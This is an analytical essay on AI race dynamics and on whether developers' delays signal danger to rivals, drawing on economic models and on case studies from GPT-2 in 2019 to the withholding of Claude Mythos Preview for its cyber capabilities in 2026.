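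Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In another case, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and American leaders had many other reasons to hurry. Still, both suggest that a leading developer's safety announcement may spur rivals on if it also sounds like a claim to be ahead.

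### Learning from someone else's accident

In some industries, companies do stop after a competitor's accident. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) opens with the example of Airbus. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 jet without waiting for a fire of its own.

In their model, several companies try out a new technology that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. A bad technology breaks down at random, and each breakdown costs the company using it money. Every company sees what the others choose and what happens to them. In the simplest version, a good technology never breaks down, so one failure anywhere proves that the technology is bad, and all the companies then switch permanently to the safe alternative.

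In this model, all companies share the hazard, each bears the losses from its own breakdowns, and none wins a prize for being first. AI developers may share hazards, but the other two conditions fit them badly. They also have less information than the companies in the model. Airbus knew about the incidents on Boeing's aircraft, whereas a rival AI developer may know only that the leader has slowed down, which it could have done without any failure.

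The model also explains how companies become overconfident when nothing seems to go wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is bad, and that a bad one fails about once a year. If one company uses it for a year without trouble, the chance that it is bad falls to 27%. If three companies do, it falls below 5%. Keller and Rady found that companies experiment when a lone company would already have stopped, partly because they expect to learn from one another. But these percentages assume that every failure is public. If the companies hid their failures, a quiet year would be much weaker evidence of safety.

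Companies often have a reason to hide what went wrong. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms competing on a promising line of research that may turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end says nothing and moves to a safer, less valuable project. Its rival keeps working on the hopeless one, which leaves the first firm with less competition on the safer project. Secrecy can also lead a firm to abandon a good line of research too early, because it may become pessimistic when it sees no success from its competitor.

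If a hazard would damage only the company that ran into it, a leading developer that found it might prefer to let its rivals find out for themselves. It has more reason to warn them if their accident would hurt it too, for example by provoking a ban on the whole industry. If developers reason this way, the hazards they publicise will tend to be those whose harm spreads beyond the company responsible. Rivals have the least self-interest in stopping for these hazards, because they would bear only part of the harm.

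Akcigit and Liu propose a scheme in which firms pay regular instalments to a third party, which then rewards them for reporting dead ends promptly. A similar fund for AI hazards would pay the leading developer to warn its rivals, but they would still have to decide whether to act.

### What recent models predict

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing forever is no longer in their interest.

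For example, suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both keep pace with safety research. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both are better off holding back when that risk exceeds 5%. But each might be tempted to race ahead alone, because it would gain at the other's expense.

When the firms do hold back, the leader waits while the follower races at full speed until it has caught up. So a rival that speeds up after the leader slows down has not necessarily dismissed the danger, though an observer could easily think it has. The test is whether the rival slows down once it draws level, which outsiders may find hard to see. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

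Gan is less hopeful about a company that slows down alone. In Gan's baseline, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Several of the baseline's figures come from a worked example by AI Futures Project. A shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The rivals' response also depends on how the prize works, and it need not reinforce the first company's restraint.

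Gan calculates how much safety a developer must gain before it will accept another month of delay. The cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, is about 1.39 in the baseline. A racing developer accepts one more month only if the delay cuts that total by at least 0.083. Without the contest for the prize, a cut of 0.0075 would be enough. These figures don't show how competitive real developers are, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's developers would devote half their computing power to capability research.

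In both models the companies already know how dangerous racing is, so they can't learn about a hazard by watching a competitor slow down. In the model by Patell and Guest, discussed earlier, the hidden fact is whether a state would misuse powerful AI. The numerical example of the rival does combine a hidden danger with a race, but only crudely, because it takes the leader's behaviour as given. A leader that expected its rivals to speed up might not slow down.

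*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people respond to danger and to one another. Pairs of people raced over several rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

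People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had expected them to. Their opponents' behaviour was a better predictor. In an analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after an opponent's unsafe move, and players were more likely to switch to safety after an opponent's safe move. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks than those behind, though this pattern was less consistent.

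If developers behaved like these players, a leader's slowdown might encourage a rival to be cautious by setting an example and easing its fear of falling behind. That is the opposite of the temptation in the numerical example. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so the results need repeating. The players could also see each other's moves, and AI developers mostly can't.

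### How caution can spread

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure leads others to copy it. His main example is the pressure from recruits described earlier, and he says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if companies share their risk analyses. For this to work, a rival only has to expect to lose something by being the company that carried on.

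In the numerical example, a rival with a 40% chance of sharing the hazard gained 8.8 by pressing on after a convincing slowdown. This rival would stop if recruits and customers expected every developer to pause after a credible warning and a company that refused would lose 10. After the doubtful slowdown, the penalty needed to stop the same rival would be about 39. A rival that saw no danger would stop only if the penalty were above 60. Public expectations are most likely to change the behaviour of a company that is already close to stopping.

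Liability law could also push a rival to stop. Amodei and thezvi both support making AI companies liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that had read a competitor's description of a fault and ignored it might struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful. If liability raised the cost of an accident from 200 to 250, the same rival would expect to lose 64 by pressing on and would stop even without pressure from customers. An unexplained slowdown would strengthen the case against the company much less, because it could reply that nobody had told it what to look for.

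Amodei's evidence is mostly his own account of how other companies reacted, and he doesn't name the practices they adopted. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and so mislead the companies they turn down about how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

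Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real". He also admits a tension in his strategy, since a company has more influence over others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. If a company slows down, its example influences rivals most at the start, while it is still in front, and may influence them less if they overtake it.

Some practices also spread much more easily than others. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same commitment. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to Amodei advocated similar steps across the industry. This is better evidence for his argument than the recruitment stories, although the companies may have signed mainly to please the government. But as Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties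 and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, developers race as fast as before because each still gains just as much from speeding up. A company can admit an evaluator without falling behind its competitors, but it would fall behind if it paused a training run and they did not.

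## Two early delays: GPT-2 in 2019 and the first Claude in 2022

Holding back a finished model is usually a bigger sacrifice for a developer than giving an evaluator access, but a smaller one than pausing a training run. OpenAI did it publicly in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, and Anthropic did it privately in 2022 with the first version of Claude. Both companies delayed only the release and went on to build better models.

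### OpenAI's warning

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model predicted the next word in a text, so it could continue almost any passage it was given. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI declined to release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also withheld the dataset and the training code, but published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size.

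OpenAI didn't expect the hold to achieve much. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many reproduced it at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, lists three uses for that time: testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

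OpenAI's announcement of the delay included enough detail for other developers to judge the danger for themselves. They could read samples of GPT-2's writing and learn that about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and that it made mistakes such as describing fires that burned under water. But the announcement also showed competitors how to build a similar model, or a better one. OpenAI explained that GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and that it expected more computing power and data to improve results further.

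In May OpenAI turned the hold into a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

| 2019 | OpenAI's largest public version | Other developers around that time |
|---|---|---|
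| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face and the makers of Grover hold back large models |
| August | 774 million | AI21 Labs releases only a 345-million version of its model; Nvidia trains an 8.3-billion model; two Brown University researchers publish a 1.5-billion copy of GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Salesforce has already released a slightly larger model |

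OpenAI set this schedule partly by watching other developers. When it published the May version, it judged that many of them could already train a comparable model, so withholding that version would have protected the public less than it had in February.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. The 72% figure is slightly inflated because a person had picked some of the samples. In a later survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI reasoned that moving from the 774-million-parameter version to the full model added little danger, and this made it more willing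 to release the full model.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies and got it to write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had. Machine-written text was also hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and the company thought a detector working alone would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that also mislabelled 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

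By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. It conceded that it couldn't know about every threat.

That result doesn't show whether the February warning was mistaken. The danger may always have been small, or the delay may have kept the most useful version away from people who would have abused it. However, the Brown University copy had been public for more than two months by then, and OpenAI still knew of no serious abuse. This makes it a little more likely that the danger was small, although the copy is a weak test because few people had heard of it.

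### Whether anyone else held back

Hugging Face built a conversational program on GPT-2 in May and decided not to release the large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large version of Grover, a model that wrote news articles. According to OpenAI, both teams explicitly adopted a staged release approach similar to its own. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model.

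Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, was among those who replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, notes that he decided not to publish his copy. Leahy explained in June that he was less worried about GPT-2 itself than about the need for a habit of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. He changed his plans without accepting that GPT-2 was a serious hazard.

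Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two researchers at Brown, chose instead to release their model. They argued that others could easily repeat their work and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI also cited better detection when it released the full model in November. By then Salesforce had published CTRL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, so OpenAI was no longer withholding anything unusual. It had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

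None of this amounts to a slowdown. Hugging Face and the Grover team restricted models they had already built, and Nvidia trained a model with the same design as GPT-2 but more than five times as large. OpenAI didn't slow down either. The team there that later founded Anthropic led the training of GPT-3, which had over 173 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

It is also unclear how many of the developers that held back did so because they believed the warning. The Grover team had its own evidence, having found that readers could judge the model's articles more plausible than propaganda written by people. AI21 Labs pointed out that the version it released was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2, which looks more like following a convention than making a separate judgement about danger. Developers probably lost little money by following the convention,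 since these were research models that earned little or nothing. And because the harm would have fallen mainly on the public, a profit-seeking developer had little reason to go further.

OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. It had found discussing unreleased models with other organisations awkward, because this meant talking candidly about proprietary work, and it often didn't know whom to contact. A public warning reached groups that OpenAI wouldn't have known to approach.

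### The charge of publicity

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought it had handled the announcement badly and that hinting at dangers without evidence was itself risky. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for release, which its author felt had received too little careful thought. The author didn't claim to know which side was right.

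Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation of hype but also described the size of the advance. In late 2016 the writer had searched an earlier dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence, whereas GPT-2 could write a whole story about English-speaking unicorns.

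OpenAI gained from the attention, and it ended both its February and November announcements by inviting readers to apply for jobs. It also gave up little by holding the model back, because it wasn't selling GPT-2 and still published the paper that described it. A company that had seen no danger could have done the same and gotten the same publicity, so the hold alone was poor evidence of danger. The samples and the partners' experiments were better evidence, since readers could check the samples themselves and OpenAI didn't carry out all the experiments.

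However, OpenAI chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access during a staged release, partly because testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI could have answered the charge of hype more convincingly with this arrangement.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release AI systems, notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years after GPT-2. It also describes how easily a staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and somebody leaked the model twelve days later.

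### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with Clark and several other colleagues. There they faced a similar decision and made it with much less publicity.

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up the whole field, and was wary even of demonstrating what its most advanced models could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

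In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. The interviewer had remarked that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing, and Amodei offered the delay as evidence against that view. He said the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was, and that the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one that started a race.

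It isn't clear which six months he meant. If he counted back from the launch in March 2023, Claude could have gone on sale in about September 2022. Anthropic would then have waited about two and a half months before ChatGPT appeared and another three and a half afterwards. Only the first part of that wait could have helped avoid starting a race, because OpenAI had started one by December. Anthropic may have spent the rest on safety work, turning a research model into a product, or both. If he counted forward from spring 2022, the six months would have ended at about the time ChatGPT came out, and the wait from then until March would need another explanation.

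The cost is just as hard to establish. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei calling the decision "very commercially expensive", and he believes Anthropic lost an early lead with consumers because of it. Any dollar figure would be a guess about how Claude would have sold before people had seen from ChatGPT what a chatbot could do. The decision's value as evidence depends on the loss that Anthropic's leaders expected, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anybody expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. Anthropic must have expected some demand, or it would have had no reason to worry about a race. But it probably didn't knowingly give up anything as valuable as ChatGPT turned out to be.

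### CSET's reading and Altman's objection

CSET's paper *Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic's delay as an example of a costly signal. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper classed the lost business as an instalment cost, one of its four kinds of costly signal.

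CSET was less impressed by OpenAI. After ChatGPT appeared, Google created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews to release products sooner. CSET thought this closely resembled the race to the bottom OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI had also drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and users' ability to get around its models' safety rules. CSET concluded that a company's other behaviour can obscure the signals it sends on purpose.

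One of those authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, describes an email in which Sam Altman reprimanded her for the paper. He told her it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. Altman also tried to remove her from the board in the weeks before it dismissed him in November 2023, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a claim by a single unnamed source in the New Yorker that he set directors against one another to do it.

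Altman returned within five days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that during the negotiations he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Toner resigned from the board. In her first long interview about the affair, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

The paper may have been only an excuse for trying to remove Toner from the board. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who described the offending passage as "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read". Gwern thought that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint more directors who agreed with him. If so, the dispute was about control of the board and is weak evidence about whether CSET judged the two companies fairly.

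Altman's stated objection still makes sense in terms of signalling. Regulators have reason to discount a company's praise of its own caution, but they might listen to an OpenAI director who praised a competitor. Altman was worried about what a government agency would conclude, and CSET had written the paper mainly to help policymakers interpret such signals.

### What a rival could have learned from Claude

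The delay of Claude was a poor signal to other developers in 2022 because they had no announcement to react to. Anthropic had given selected outside researchers access to the model that year, so a few people outside the company knew about it. But the delay could not have influenced a competitor that didn't know the model existed.

Rumours about Claude might have been worse than silence. Some online commentators have guessed that word of it reached OpenAI and encouraged the company to build ChatGPT, though the person who proposed this gave it only about a 30% chance. If so, OpenAI learned that Anthropic had an impressive chatbot but learned little or nothing about why Anthropic was holding it back.

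Anthropic couldn't easily have solved the problem by announcing its decision, either. To show rivals what it was giving up, it would have had to show them that Claude was good, and it feared that a good demonstration, among other things, would start a race. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 within about six months of OpenAI's public warning. OpenAI had less to lose by giving competitors ideas, because it had no product to protect. Keeping quiet was part of Anthropic's restraint, so other developers couldn't see that restraint and copy it.

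Even a rival that knew about the delay and the reasons for it would have learned more about Anthropic than about Claude. Amodei cited uncertainty about a new technology and fear of a race. He didn't mention a failed test or a particular fault, so competitors would have had nothing specific to look for in their own models. CSET called the delay a signal of restraint, which a company can show without having found any danger.

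The delay could still build Anthropic's reputation once the company disclosed it in March 2023. By then Anthropic had already given up the benefits of an earlier launch, so outsiders didn't have to trust a promise, though they did have to take the company's word that Claude could have launched sooner. A young company might also have waited because it lacked computing power or wasn't ready to serve customers, and outsiders had little way to rule this out. The early researchers could confirm that the model existed, but not why Anthropic hadn't released it.

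Some observers also took the delay to mean that Anthropic would only release models slightly weaker than the best available, and they felt misled when it launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024 as an advance on the best existing models. The delay was evidence only that Anthropic had once preferred not to go first. Anthropic began selling Claude within four months of ChatGPT's launch, so a rival could equally have concluded that it would follow whenever another developer released first.

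A reputation for restraint also makes it harder for a company to warn others later by delaying a release, because a cautious company's delays are weaker evidence of danger. To persuade a rival that remembers 2022, Anthropic would need to say what it had found. It disclosed much more in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks and, as DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, published a 244-page report on it.

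## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, gives the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason. Mythos Preview could do this without human help in major operating systems and web browsers. Some of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers didn't yet know about. The model could help defenders find and fix such flaws, but it could also help attackers use them to break in.

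Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations, for cybersecurity use only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them all to fix as many security flaws as they could before other developers built models with similar skills.

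Rivals already knew something was coming. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reports that about two weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post about Mythos. In the post, Anthropic warned of a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

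Anthropic held back the release but continued its capability work. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and the company was already developing the next models it meant to sell. Anthropic did say that it delayed wide internal use for 24 hours to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before.

Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The company's leaders chose to do so at their own discretion and could reverse the decision at any time.

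The main cost was the money Anthropic would have earned by selling the model between April and June, when it released a similar one. If developers recoup much of a model's cost within a few months of release, as Willison's post argued, nine weeks without general sales could be a serious loss. But Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve every customer anyway, in which case it lost less by withholding the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) points out that models with these skills need a lot of computing power.

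Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use to Glasswing participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure reflects the price it charged, not what it spent to run the model.

In return, some of the world's largest technology companies tried Anthropic's best model on their own code. Anthropic also briefed senior American officials on what the model could do, while the government was trying to label the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute had begun when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

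Withholding the model probably also helped Anthropic compete. Its partners had agreed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so Anthropic alone could use it for ordinary programming and AI research. Rivals would also have found it harder to distil a model they couldn't query freely. A developer that was bluffing about the danger would have gained the same advantages, so outsiders needed to test the model to check the claim.

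### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

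The other kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first contact to complete control. The institute (AISI) estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but it wasn't ahead on everything. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that the model completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several other models. Its advantage was clearer on tasks that required long sequences of actions.

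The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Axios reported that some security experts argued that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. But Mythos Preview did find one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security.

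In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Its existence is further evidence that Anthropic kept developing the model while withholding it from the public.

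AISI expected other developers to build models like Mythos Preview, and one was already close. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber skills were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. At least OpenAI therefore faced the same hazard.

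### OpenAI's restrictions and Altman's criticism

OpenAI had begun restricting access to its models' cyber capabilities two months before Anthropic's announcement. On 5 February it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability on its own risk scale. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking a precautionary approach (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, announced a way for vetted users to do riskier security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitoring software sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

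On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and that only vetted defenders could use. heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* presented the model as OpenAI's response to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called the model an expansion of the February programme and did not mention Anthropic.

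OpenAI also cited its own tests, in which its models' scores on a capture-the-flag benchmark rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company was now planning each release as though the new model might reach the High level.

Both accounts may be partly right. A week is very little time to train and test a new model version, so OpenAI had probably started earlier, though it could have brought the launch forward after hearing about Mythos. OpenAI's benchmark scores suggest that it didn't need Anthropic to tell it about the danger.

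Anthropic withheld its whole model, even from people who wanted it for work unrelated to security, while OpenAI restricted the version with fewer refusals. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and expected similar safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models it would release next. So a week after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI still planned to sell general models widely. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

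Altman was blunter in an interview that month, accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. He compared the company to somebody who builds a bomb, says they were about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million if they choose you as a customer. The comparison is unfair about the money, since Anthropic was offering $100 million worth of free use, though free use can also win customers who will pay later.

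Altman also suggested that some people wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group and were using fear to justify it. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that developers would have to release some very dangerous models differently. His company had already rated its models High for the same skill, so he seems to have objected less to the claim of danger than to Anthropic's choice of who got access. He also had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor's product. By September he was publicly supporting Anthropic's call for developers to slow down.

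On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported tests suggesting that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI offered a version with fewer guardrails, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A month is probably too short to build such a model from scratch, so OpenAI had likely done much of the work before Anthropic said anything.

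### Brin's appeal and Google's restrictions

Google's response is harder to interpret. *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, an August Reuters report in The Business Times, describes an April meeting at which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees and urged Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead with Mythos Preview. The account comes from one unnamed person, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

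Mythos Preview's performance could explain Brin's appeal just as well as Anthropic's caution could. He would have had at least as much reason to worry if Anthropic had put the model on general sale. Google's Gemini had briefly overtaken its competitors in November 2025 and then fallen behind again. People familiar with the project blamed limited computing power, disagreements between its leaders and a slow bureaucracy. Brin had also rallied staff after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, so a competitor's success had been enough to prompt him before.

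By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it performed worse than rivals' models in internal tests. Outsiders who knew only that the model was late could have mistaken the delay for caution.

Google restricted a cyber model of its own on 21 July, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Popa and Flynn (2026) explained in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that the technology could help attackers as well as defenders, so only governments and trusted partners would get the model at first. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced a wider programme, Fairwind, for that model's successor. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* links that restriction to the model's looser cyber safeguards and refers to the company's safety framework.

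| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Who could use it | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (riskier cyber work only) | Vetted users | Precaution under its own risk framework |
| 7 April | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Over 50 organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws |
| 14 April | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals |
| 7 May | OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewer guardrails |
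| 21 July | Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Useful to attackers too |
| 2 September | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | More than 650 partners | Looser safeguards |

Google did not credit Anthropic's example when it explained these limits. Both companies wrote of giving defenders a "head start", but OpenAI had already promised in February to get its best tools to defenders first. Google could have taken the idea from Anthropic or OpenAI, or thought of it independently.

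Google had an unusual opportunity to judge the danger for itself because, as a Glasswing partner, it could run Mythos Preview on its own software. Testing the model directly gives much better evidence than a competitor's announcement. Popa and Flynn don't mention that experience, so it isn't clear whether it influenced Google's decision.

### A danger that other developers want to build

When Anthropic warned rivals about the model's skill at finding software flaws, it also pointed them to a product they could build, because customers will pay for that skill. By contrast, no competitor wants to copy a defect, such as a model's habit of deleting files it should have left alone.

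Anthropic also gave rivals some idea of how to build such a model by attributing its cyber skill to its broader ability to understand and change complex software. Platformer observed that the danger had emerged without any specialised cyber training, from general improvements that every other developer was pursuing. A rival could conclude that its own models would acquire the same skill if it kept making them better at programming. That made the warning more relevant to the rival but also made the skill look easier to achieve.

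The earlier numerical example shows how this can change a rival's decision. After a convincing slowdown, continuing was worth −4 to the rival, so it stopped. Suppose the leader's announcement also reveals a product, and the rival expects to gain an extra 10 from it by continuing. Continuing is now worth 6, so the rival continues, even though it believes the warning just as firmly.

How much a rival learns about the capability depends on what it already knows. OpenAI probably learned little from Anthropic about what was possible, because its own scores had nearly tripled in three months and it had predicted in February that many developers would soon offer models with strong cyber skills. A company that was further behind or had neglected programming could have learned more.

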